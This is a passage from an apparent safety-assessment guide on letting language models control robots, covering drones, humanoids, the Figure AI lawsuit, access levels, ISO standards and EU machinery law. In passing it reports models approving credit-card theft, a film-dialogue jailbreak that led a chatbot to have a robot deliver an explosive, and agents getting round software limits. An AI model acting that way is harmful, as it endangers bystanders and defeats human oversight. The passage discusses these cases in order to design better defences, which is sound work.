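Weight alone is a poor way to choose between robot dogs. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists a weight of 33.8 kg and a maximum nominal speed of 1.6 m/s for Spot, which is larger than the Go2. At that speed, Spot has about 43 J of kinetic energy. The basic Go2 weighs less than half as much but has slightly more energy at 2.5 m/s, so choosing it for its lower weight would not make a full-speed collision gentler. Spot would still do more damage by falling on someone, and its nominal speed also needs testing.

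### A small indoor drone

The example drone weighs 80 g, a little more than an egg. It has four propellers inside a plastic cage and no gripper.

| | Indoor drone |
|---|---|
| Mass | 80 g |
| Top speed | 8 m/s |
| Energy | 2.6 J |
| Force | Impact of up to about 610 N on the face; steady push of less than 2 N |
| Payload | Perhaps 20 g, if a person attaches it |
| Surroundings | A closed room with adults in safety glasses and nobody on stairs or a ladder |
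| Physical limits | Weight, motor power and the cage; the top speed needs a test |
| What the argument supports | Serious injury is very unlikely, but the camera needs a separate decision |

A drone of this size can't clamp anyone against a wall with much force, because its total thrust is only about 1.6 N if the propellers can lift twice its weight. Almost all of the danger comes from fast impacts, edges and blades.

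The spring model gives an impact force of about 610 N against the face, which is higher than the drone's weight suggests and close to the force that can break an upper jaw. The real force is probably much lower, because a light plastic frame bends and may crack, spreading the blow over a longer time. The assessor should check how much the frame softens the blow by flying the drone into an impact gauge a few times, including hits with its hardest part, which is often the battery or the camera mount.

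The lightest drone categories could include both this drone and one that weighs just under 250 g and flies at 19 m/s. The heavier drone has about 45 J of kinetic energy, more than 17 times as much as this one, and by the spring model it would hit a face with a force of about 2,500 N. Knowing that a drone weighs under 250 g is therefore not enough to decide whether an agent should be allowed to fly it in a room full of people.

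The top speed is less certain than the weight because many drones have a beginner mode and a faster one, and the agent may be able to switch between them. A drone can also gain speed by diving. Even with its motors off, it would reach about 7 m/s in a fall from a 2.5 m ceiling, ignoring air resistance. The test therefore has to include the fastest mode and a powered dive.

The drone should not be called harmless, mainly because of the risk to eyes, for which the standards give no acceptable force. The tips of a propeller with 4 cm blades turning 20,000 times a minute move at about 84 m/s, more than ten times the speed of the drone.

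The Abbreviated Injury Scale mainly grades the threat to life, so an injury that blinds one eye may fall below grade 3. The argument from hardware limits, as stated, could therefore hold even for a robot that blinds someone in one eye. An assessor should treat any likely eye injury, whatever its grade, as a reason to refuse to let a language model control the robot.

Two physical measures can deal with most of this danger. One is a cage that covers the propellers from above, below and around the sides. A ring around the propellers stops the blades from hitting a wall, but a finger or a lock of hair can still get in from above. If children might handle the drone, the gaps in the cage have to be small enough to keep out a child's finger. The other measure is safety glasses for everyone in the room.

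The agent can't remove either, but people can. Someone may take the cage off to get a longer flight, or a crash may crack it, so a person has to inspect it before each flight.

The drone's payload is so small that an assessor could overlook it. A razor blade weighs about a gram, and an 80 g drone could carry one at full speed if someone taped it to the frame. The agent can't attach a blade itself, so the owner needs to control who can handle the drone between flights.

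The drone can also cause an accident without much contact. A person on a ladder may fall if it flies at their face, and someone pouring boiling water may jerk their hand. If it flies over a hob, its propellers could blow a paper towel into a flame. These hazards depend on where the drone can fly, and a closed door or a net limits that better than a boundary in its software.

This leaves open what the drone may film. From head height, its camera can see over partitions and capture the text on a whiteboard or an unlocked screen. It might also film through an upper-floor window into a room that a robot on the ground couldn't see. In *Project Pilot*, models wrote programs that could follow a particular person, and an 80 g drone can carry a camera good enough for that.

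Small drones usually send their video to a nearby computer, where the agent can store it, so a short battery life limits how long the drone can film, but not how long the agent can keep the video. A TurtleBot can still drive with its camera covered because it has a laser scanner, but a small drone may be unable to hold its position without its camera. The owner could use a drone that finds its position from radio beacons, or one whose only camera points at the floor. Otherwise, the people in the room have to decide whether to accept being filmed, and they are entitled to refuse even if the drone could never hurt them.

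### A humanoid

The example humanoid is a small one. It weighs 35 kg, stands 1.3 m tall and can hold 3 kg in one hand.

| | Humanoid |
|---|---|
| Mass | 35 kg |
| Top speed | 2 m/s walking, 5 m/s at the hand |
| Energy | 70 J walking, 206 J in a fall |
| Force | About 2,500 N for a blow to the forehead; 343 N from its weight alone |
| Payload | 3 kg in one hand |
| Surroundings | A room that people share with the robot |
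| Physical limits | Weight, height and motor power; its balance depends on software |
| What the argument supports | No access while anyone is within reach of its arms or its fall |

If the robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.6 m, the fall releases

$$E = mgh = 35 \times 9.8 \times 0.6 \approx 206 \text{ J}$$

This is almost 500 times the energy of an empty TurtleBot at full speed, and it doesn't include any energy from the arm motors. Only part of it would reach a person underneath, because the floor and the robot's joints would absorb the rest. But about a quarter of this energy was enough to fracture skulls in the cadaver tests.

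The danger continues after the fall. The robot weighs 343 N, and the limit for clamping an adult's chest is 140 N. If most of that weight rests on someone's chest, they may struggle to breathe, and an emergency stop won't help because the force comes from the robot's weight rather than its motors. A healthy adult could probably push the robot off, but a small child might not be able to.

A person on the floor isn't the only one in danger. Suppose that the arm has an effective mass of 3 kg and the hand moves at 5 m/s. Against a free head of 4 kg, the combined mass of the collision is about 1.7 kg, and with a forehead stiffness of 150 N/mm the spring model gives

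$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k} = 5\sqrt{1.71 \times 150{,}000} \approx 2{,}500 \text{ N}$$

The force of this blow is almost twenty times the 130 N limit for the forehead. With a 3 kg object in the hand, the force rises to about 3,000 N. With an empty hand, the arm would have to slow to about 0.26 m/s to stay within the limit, which is too slow for much of the work people want a humanoid to do.

Making the arms weaker would not stop the robot from falling. If the agent can stop or disrupt the program that keeps the robot balanced, it can make the robot fall at any time. The program would also be hard to replace with a physical limit, because it has to run hundreds of times a second and respond to every movement.

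Humanoids are also the hardest machines to keep away from hazards around them. Designers give them legs and hands so that they can use things made for people, including stairs, ovens, medicine bottles and knives. To be of much use in a kitchen, a humanoid must be able to open cupboards, which lets it reach whatever is inside. So even a soft, slow humanoid that could never fall would fail premise 3 in most homes.

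The owner can reduce some of these hazards. A hoist attached to the robot's back prevents a fall if the rope is short enough and the hoist can hold the robot's full weight when it drops suddenly, but the arms can still hit someone. A fence placed farther away than the robot could reach in a fall protects people outside it from both hazards, although the robot might still throw something. The argument for letting a language model control the robot then depends on keeping people out of the fenced area, and the robot's physical limits matter mainly for working out how large that area has to be.

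### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI, a US humanoid manufacturer, faces a public dispute about how hard its robot can hit. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in federal court in Northern California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says the company dismissed several of his concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, then fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

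According to the complaint, Gruendel ran impact tests in July 2025 on the Figure 02, then the company's newest robot. The robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", according to passages of the complaint quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. Gruendel calculated that these forces were more than twice what is needed to fracture an adult's skull.

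He also alleges that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing beside the robot and leaving a gash about 6 mm deep in the stainless-steel door.

Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court. *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI's robot could 'fracture'* (Ngo, 2025) reports that, according to the suit, the company gave him a different reason at the time, a "change in business direction". Gruendel is asking for damages and a jury trial. These reports date from the days after he filed the suit, when no court had tested his claims.

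A court may decide why Figure fired him without determining how hard the robot hits. The force of the robot's hit is much easier to establish, because an independent laboratory could repeat the test with a gauge.

The figures in the complaint are physically plausible. The example humanoid's arm also reaches almost twenty times the forehead limit, without an extreme effective mass or speed. This doesn't confirm Gruendel's measurements, but it shows that a robot wouldn't have to be unusually powerful to produce them.

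"Twenty times the threshold of pain" is also imprecise. Under the limits in DGUV's table, it could mean anything from 1,300 N, for clamping a face, to 8,800 N, for a free blow to a thigh. To compare the result with a skull fracture, an assessor would need the force in newtons, the contact area and the stiffness of the gauge. The gash in the refrigerator is even harder to interpret, because a hard knuckle may tear a thin steel door at a force that would not tear it if applied with a flat hand.

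Other allegations concern whether safeguards last. Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could*, reports Gruendel's claim that the chief engineer removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked. Gizmodo adds that, according to the suit, the company began work on an emergency stop and then largely abandoned it. If these claims are true, an assessor who approved the robot based on its original design would have relied on safeguards that the company later dropped.

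Gruendel also says the company had no formal system for reporting incidents when he joined. If so, near misses would have gone unrecorded, and a clean safety record from that period would be weak evidence that nothing had happened.

The Figure 02 was more than a laboratory prototype, as Landymore reports that the company says its robots completed an 11-month deployment at a BMW factory. But the allegations may not apply to the company's next model, the Figure 03, which Ngo describes as designed for household chores. A different arm may hit harder or less hard, and the manufacturer can publish measurements of its force.

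### What would reverse each verdict

The four machines can't be ranked by danger on weight or kinetic energy alone. The drone weighs about a fiftieth as much as the TurtleBot yet has six times its kinetic energy. But the TurtleBot can push much harder than the drone if it traps someone. For each machine, one change is enough to reverse the conclusion about whether it could seriously injure someone by hitting or falling on them.

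| Machine and place | Serious injury from a blow or fall? | Change that reverses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot 4 on a flat, closed floor | Very unlikely | Place: an open staircase with people below |
| Go2 in a room with standing adults | Possible | Speed: a physical limit of 1 m/s on every movement |
| 80 g drone with caged blades | Very unlikely | Speed: 19 m/s instead of 8 m/s |
| 35 kg humanoid in a shared room | Possible | Place: nobody within reach of its arms or its fall |

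The speed limit would remove the main concern about the Go2 colliding with standing adults, making its assessment much like the TurtleBot's. People could still trip over it, so it would remain unsuitable for a busy corridor. The limit would not improve the assessment if it were only a setting that the agent could change.

The higher speed raises the drone's energy from 2.6 to 14 J and the modelled force on the face from 610 to about 1,460 N. Increasing its weight to 250 g at the original 8 m/s would have a similar effect, producing a force of about 1,060 N, still well above the force that can break a jaw.

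A change of payload can reverse either of the two favourable verdicts. Adding a razor blade would be enough to reverse the drone's. A fully loaded TurtleBot with a blade fixed to its front could press the blade into an ankle with up to 127 N, although a blunt bumper pressing with the same force would stay within the limit for the lower leg.

The favourable verdicts are also much easier to reverse than the unfavourable ones. Somebody can open a door to a staircase or tape a blade to a drone in a few seconds, perhaps without knowing that the assessment depended on it. Making the Go2 safe in a collision with a person takes an engineer and new tests, and the humanoid needs a fence that people stay behind every day. The TurtleBot's approval should therefore list the closed door and the maximum load, and the drone's should list the cage, the glasses and the tested top speed.

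## Deciding how much access to give

Once an assessor knows how badly a robot could injure someone, its owner has to decide how much of it to let a language model control. The owner can base much of that decision on the measurements and tests. Whether to give the model any control also depends on what the access is for and who has to live with the robot.

### Matching access to the findings

If the worst possible injury is below grade 3 even when the assessor ignores every limit that software enforces, every premise of the argument from hardware limits holds, and the model can have direct access. If the injury stays below grade 3 only because of a software limit, the model should reach the robot only through an interface it can't change. If a serious injury is possible even while the limits work, somebody has to approve each command or the room has to be empty.

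The table applies this to the four levels of access.

| What the model does | No serious injury, even without software limits | No serious injury while a software limit works | Serious injury possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code that a person can read first | Direct access | Separate safety controller | Empty room |
| Chooses from a menu of skills | Direct access | Menu on a computer that the agent can't change | Approval of each skill, or an empty room |
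| Sends speeds or positions | Direct access | Separate safety controller | Approval of each short movement, or an empty room |
| Sets motor torques | Direct access | Separate safety controller that limits speed and force | Empty room |

The language model can have direct access to the desk arm in the closed laboratory and the TurtleBot in its pen. The Go2 needs a separate controller that limits every movement to 1 m/s, and people still have to keep their hands out of its joints. The humanoid should run only in an empty room, and so should the desk arm in the kitchen unless the family can remove every serious hazard within its reach.

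A fixed set of skills is easier to check than free movement, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly. The simulated hospital robot that Nakao and Takemoto tested had 11 skills, which allows 161,051 five-step sequences. Nobody can check them all, so each skill has to be safe whatever the robot did before it.

In the middle column, only the safety controller protects people from serious injury, so it should meet at least performance level d, the level ISO requires for stronger industrial robots, even if the robot is in Class I.

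Having a person approve each command works only if the command produces a short movement that ends by itself and the person can see where it will end. It doesn't work for code or torques. A program can send commands far faster than anyone can check them, and reading the program beforehand may not reveal the danger. The command that sent a robot dog towards a table of people would have looked ordinary to someone reading it.

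A room that must stay empty while the robot runs needs a lock, or a door switch that cuts the robot's power through wiring the agent can't reach. Somebody also has to check the room before others come in, because the agent may have left a gas tap open or a heavy box on the edge of a shelf.

### What "justified" adds to "unlikely to injure"

Direct access is justified if serious injury is very unlikely, the benefit is worth the remaining harm, no safer arrangement would work as well, and the people at risk have agreed to it. A robot can meet the first condition and fail all the others, like an arm that bruises a colleague once a week while fetching pens.

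The relevant benefit of direct access is its improvement over the next safest arrangement, such as having a person approve each command. If the model sends a command every five seconds, that person has to make 720 decisions an hour and might as well do the job themselves. Removing the approval step saves substantial work in that case, but almost none if the model sends only ten commands a day.

Owners should also check that the robot is worth using. According to an index Anthropic describes, robots can already do three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3%.

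Simulation is often a good substitute for a real robot in research. For Drone-Bench, Andon Labs reproduced each task in software so it could run the models many times, and much faster than with a real drone. Those runs were enough to show that mapping was the weak point. But Anthropic says that more realistic and varied experiments would be needed to assess what the models could do in actual operations. It makes sense to give a model control of the real machine only when simulation is no longer enough to answer the research question.

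The other alternative is to have a person control the robot. In *Butter-Bench*, people steering the robot remotely did far better than the best model. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, so the owner should compare a person with a current model on the actual job. If a person with a hand controller can do the job in ten minutes a week, there is little reason to expose anyone to a model's mistakes.

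Everyone within the robot's reach has to agree to its use, including people who get nothing out of it. They need to know the worst it could do to them, what it records and how to stop it. They also have to be able to refuse without losing anything important. An employee whose manager is proud of the new robot may not feel free to refuse, so the owner should offer a place to work away from it.

A toddler in the kitchen can't agree to the risk from a robot. Parents often accept small risks for their children, but usually for the child's own benefit, and saving the adults some washing-up is a weaker reason. Visitors and night cleaners can agree only if somebody asks them, which in practice means keeping the robot off while they are there.

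Two experiments with the desk arm and its foam blocks justify different levels of access. In the first, the researchers want to know whether the model recovers after a block slips out of the gripper. Direct access is justified because foam squashes and slips in ways that are hard to simulate, having a person operate the arm would not answer the question, and both adults in the room accept the risk of a bruise. In the second, the researchers want to know whether the model picks the colour named in an instruction. They could test that with a few hundred pictures of blocks, so there is no reason to connect the arm, however safe it is.

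### Why ISO still wants the application assessed

ISO comes closest to accepting the argument from hardware limits, but it accepts only part of it. Its *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* sets lower reliability requirements for the safety functions of Class I robots because, as IBF Solutions explains, robots this weak can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard.

The relaxation applies only to Part 1 of the standard, which treats the robot as an incomplete machine and leaves the hazards of a particular use, such as welding or laser cutting, to Part 2. Part 2 covers the whole application, which ISO defines as the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the supporting equipment and the task program.

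An engineer who installs a conventional arm can read its task program and watch it repeat. An agent may write a new program every time it runs, so the engineer has to assess programs that haven't been written yet.

A physical limit is very useful because it applies whatever the language model tells the robot to do. It can't replace the rest of the assessment, since the workpiece may be a knife and the supporting equipment may be a stove. ISO is right to require that assessment for even the weakest arms, and it matters more with a language model in control because the model may choose the workpiece.

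### Certification and a second controller

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues reached a stricter conclusion after every model failed their tests. According to King's College London, they want independent safety certification immediately, like the certification used in aviation or medicine. Azeem says an AI system directing a robot around vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug. The researchers also warn against making a language model the only system controlling a physical robot, especially in factories, care work and homes.

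Certifying the model would be difficult, because showing that dangerous commands are rare takes thousands of runs without one, and the tests would have to be repeated for the next version. An independent laboratory could much more easily certify that an arm never pushes with more than 50 N. That certificate would remain valid if the model changed, provided the limit is physical.

An independent tester is worth having because a company that wants to sell a robot, or a researcher who wants to use one, has a reason to measure it in the pose where it exerts the least force.

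A physical limit is a much weaker way to meet the demand for a second controller. A weak motor limits how hard the robot can pull, but it doesn't stop the robot from taking someone's crutch. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, quotes Hundt on what he calls "interactive safety", where an action and its consequences may be many steps apart. A person falling after losing their crutch is a good example.

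Some of the harms in the study involve no physical contact, so limiting the robot's force could not prevent them. One model proposed that the robot show disgust on its face towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish. Several others approved stealing credit card information.

Leaving out the hardware that a harmful act requires can sometimes prevent it. A robot without an arm can't take someone's crutch, and one without a face, screen or speaker has few ways to insult anyone. But a care robot needs an arm and a voice to be useful, so it also needs something other than the model to recognize and block harmful instructions.

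The comparison with medicines is convincing for a care home but seems excessive for a TurtleBot in a pen. Azeem may well agree, since her wording is about vulnerable people.

### Layers of defence

Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argue in the journal *Science Robotics* that preset limits are no longer enough. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarizes their case. Alexander Robey, the first author, says that shutting a robot down at a predefined limit was often enough in the past because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. A robot that handles many more kinds of input needs several layers of protection.

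They propose three:

- explicit rules for the model, for example in the instructions it receives before each task
- safety checks at several stages between the model and the motors
- training data that helps the model tell safe actions from unsafe ones

Their main reason is that danger depends on context. George Pappas, the senior author, points out that a robot can safely pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The arm makes much the same movement with the same force in both cases, so a force limit can't prevent one without preventing the other.

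This is a sound objection to relying on force limits in a kitchen. It is much weaker in the laboratory, where the arm has only foam to pick up and there is hardly any context to misjudge. If a robot can't interpret its surroundings, its owner can sometimes simplify them.

The layers are also less independent than they look. Suppose each of the three lets through one dangerous command in ten. If they fail independently, one command in a thousand gets past all three, but if any wording that gets past one layer also gets past the others, one in ten still does.

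Written rules and safety training both act on the same model, so one trick may well defeat both. In the researchers' own example, instructions phrased as film dialogue led a chatbot to have a robot deliver an explosive device. Checks outside the model could be more independent, but only if they run where the agent can't change them and don't rely on a similar model to evaluate the command.

A physical limit makes a good bottom layer of protection because no instruction can override it, however it is worded. It would have done little about the explosive, since a weak robot can still carry a dangerous package. The layers above it are still needed wherever the surroundings or the payload could cause harm, which includes most homes.

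### When oversight starts to look like a cost

In *Project Pilot*, Anthropic asks for deliberate decisions about the human role in each use and doesn't propose a fixed rule. While a model is unreliable, keeping a person involved is easy to defend because the person prevents expensive mistakes. Once the model reliably does the job as well as people, Anthropic expects "real pressure to treat human oversight as a cost rather than a safeguard".

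It bases this partly on experience with coding agents. At first, people approved nearly every action, but within months they were letting the agents carry out long tasks with little intervention.

A robot's mistakes are worrying because they are often harder to undo than mistakes in code. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but a person whose hip is broken may never fully recover. Success at a task is also poor evidence of safety. A model that delivers butter correctly in 99 of 100 attempts may still drive the robot off the stairs in the other one.

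Anthropic sells the models, so it has a commercial interest in people trusting them, and its advice leaves the owner to decide when oversight can end. The argument from hardware limits is more definite. If every premise holds, the owner can stop requiring approvals on the first day, because doing so doesn't make a serious injury possible. A long run of successes is not a good reason to stop requiring them if a premise fails.

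This applies only to injury, and Anthropic names privacy alongside physical security among the things that efficiency alone should not decide.

People may also come to see the physical limit as a drawback. The desk arm takes four seconds to move a metre at 0.25 m/s, but would take one second at 1 m/s. Someone who has watched it work without incident for six months will be tempted to fit a faster arm. It helps to write down at the start, before anyone is in a hurry, what evidence would justify a change.

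### Which standards and laws apply

ISO 10218 applies only to robots in industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces that restrict public access or where the public is not reasonably expected to be. The definition includes laboratories, so the standard covers the closed laboratory but not the family kitchen. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) also excludes service robots that the public can reach.

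An industrial robot must also have a manipulator, such as an arm, that is programmable in three or more axes. The TurtleBot has none, and neither does a Go2 without an arm. The standard excludes flying robots, and it wouldn't cover the hazards of a humanoid walking. Of the machines assessed so far, only the desk arm clearly falls within its scope. An owner can still use the standard's limits and test methods for the others, but shouldn't claim that those robots comply with it.

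For homes and public places, the nearest equivalent is ISO 13482, which covers service robots. ISO published the current edition in 2014 and is revising it. The 2024 draft covers personal and commercial service robots but excludes toys, flying robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. The Go2's advertised speed of 5 m/s is 18 km/h, just under that limit.

ISO's draft revision has one section on autonomous decisions and actions and another on whether people notice the robot, both of which would be useful to someone assessing a language model. The revision was still unpublished in April 2026, so an owner who wants to rely on it should first check whether ISO has issued the final text and what changed.

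The legal position of ISO 10218 in the European Union will change on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the standard's 2025 edition to the Directive's list of harmonized standards, which gives manufacturers who follow it a presumption of compliance. The same decision abolishes the whole list from the day the Regulation takes over, less than five months after the addition.

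IBF Solutions shows that a correction to the Regulation moved the date from 14 to 20 January, though some documents give the earlier date. The Northern Ireland Assembly confirms the later date for Northern Ireland, where the Regulation also applies.

The Regulation needs its own list of standards. According to the European Commission's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), the Commission called the first decision under the Regulation a priority but had still not made it in April. Anyone who plans to rely on ISO 10218 after 20 January should check that the new list includes it.

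Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) describes two parts of the Regulation that bear on language models. A machine whose behaviour evolves through machine learning must stay within defined limits however that behaviour changes. This requirement is close to premise 2, and a physical limit is an obvious way to meet it. The Regulation also counts malicious acts by third parties as foreseeable misuse, which goes further than the "readily predictable human behaviour" in ISO 12100.

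According to the law firm, an independent body has to assess a machine if machine learning performs a safety function in it. Moving an arm is not in itself a safety function, but a second model that decides when to stop the arm probably performs one. The rule refers to self-evolving behaviour, so it may not cover a model that doesn't change after release. Even so, it is another reason to prefer a simple circuit board as the safety controller.

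The EU doesn't yet have detailed rules for AI in machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the EU exempted machinery from the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls this a two-year limbo and argues that voluntary standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

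The general safety requirements apply in the meantime, as EUROGIP points out. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonized ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology, to avoid liability. The lack of harmonized standards affects owners who rely on physical limits less than those who rely on the model, because engineers already know how to assess force and speed.

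### Who is responsible for the connection

A company that buys a finished robot and connects a language model to it may take on the manufacturer's legal duties in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, assigns those duties to anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine. That person must declare, on their "sole responsibility", that the machine complies with the law.

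A modification is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

- It changes the machine by physical or digital means after its sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes necessary either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

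Connecting a language model is a digital change, but the other conditions are harder to judge. A manufacturer that publishes a programming interface expects customers to write programs, but it may not have expected a program that invents its own tasks.

Under the last condition, oddly, whether a modification is substantial can depend on the kind of protection it requires. If the new danger calls only for a plain fence, the safety control system stays as it was, and the modification may not be substantial. If it calls for a light curtain that stops the robot, somebody has to connect the curtain to that system, and the modification probably is substantial. A hoist that keeps a humanoid upright seems to be an extra measure for stability. This is only a plain reading of the text, and a court might disagree, so a company should get legal advice before it connects anything stronger than a TurtleBot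 to a language model.

Industrial arms often come as partly completed machinery, which can't do a specific job until someone fits a tool and assigns a task. A company that completes such a machine for its own use counts as its manufacturer. The laboratory with the desk arm could therefore be a manufacturer even if it hasn't modified the arm.

The Regulation doesn't apply to machines "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A mass-produced arm probably doesn't qualify just because a researcher bought it.

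Private individuals who modify their machines for their own use don't take on the manufacturer's duties. This is understandable, since few hobbyists could produce the paperwork. But it means this law may protect the two trained adults in the laboratory more than the toddler and the grandmother in the kitchen.

The model's developer may have some duties too. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that when someone else becomes the legal provider of a high-risk AI system, the original provider must supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. Since most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, a robot's owner may not be able to rely on these duties. The owner is safer asking for the same things in the contract, along with notice before the model changes.

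Whatever the law requires, the person who connects the model to the robot is in the best position to prevent an accident, because only they can find out about the robot, the model and the room together. The robot's manufacturer doesn't know which model will control it, and the model's developer doesn't know that there is a staircase next to the desk. The person connecting them should sign the assessment and have the authority to withdraw the model's access.

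Social Europe argues that those who design, make and deploy the technology should be accountable for new risks at work. Responsibility should not pass down to whoever is standing nearest the robot. If a supervisor presses the stop button half a second late, the manager who relied on such precise timing has made a much bigger mistake.

### When to assess the robot again

An assessment applies to one robot with one set of tools, software, people and surroundings. The table lists the changes after which the model should lose access until someone has repeated the relevant part of the assessment.

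| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Speed at the tip, contact area and bluntness | Speed, force and pressure measurements |
| New payload | Collision energy and stopping distance | Impact and stopping tests with the heaviest load |
| New room or furniture | Everything about the surroundings | The hazard checklist and the search for places that could trap someone |
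| New firmware | Any limit that software enforces | All the acceptance tests |
| New model or new agent software | The list of what the agent could do and reach | The hazard checklist and the attempts to get past each limit |
| New group of people | Injury limits and agreement | The comparison with injury data, and the request for consent |
| More robots | Force limits, barriers and reset buttons | The whole assessment, with the robots acting together |

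Replacing the model requires less reassessment than replacing the arm, because the motors stay the same. The assessor still has to repeat the search for ways to cause harm, since the new model may find one that the old one missed. The owner also has to know when the model changes. Many developers let customers choose a fixed version, and a model that runs on the owner's computer changes only when somebody replaces it.

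Adding a second robot can create dangers that one robot alone doesn't pose. If two arms each press someone's face against a wall with 50 N, the total force is 100 N, well above the clamping limit of 65 N. If they push from opposite sides, the clamping force is still 50 N, but they can trap a hand where there is no wall. One arm could also press the other's reset button, or hold a cupboard open while the other reaches inside. Two arms that can each lift 1 kg may be able to lift a 2 kg pan together.

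A near miss should also suspend access, even when nothing in the table has changed, because it shows that the assessor overlooked something. The organizer who caught the robot dog prevented an injury, but someone would still have needed to recheck the distance to the next table before switching the dog back on.

The setup can change without the owner noticing. A cleaner may push a chair against the desk, or a colleague may leave scissors beside the foam blocks. A card on the robot can list the approved tool, maximum load, software versions, people and room layout, and whoever starts a session can check it against the actual setup. If anything differs, the robot stays off until the person who signed the assessment has reviewed the difference.
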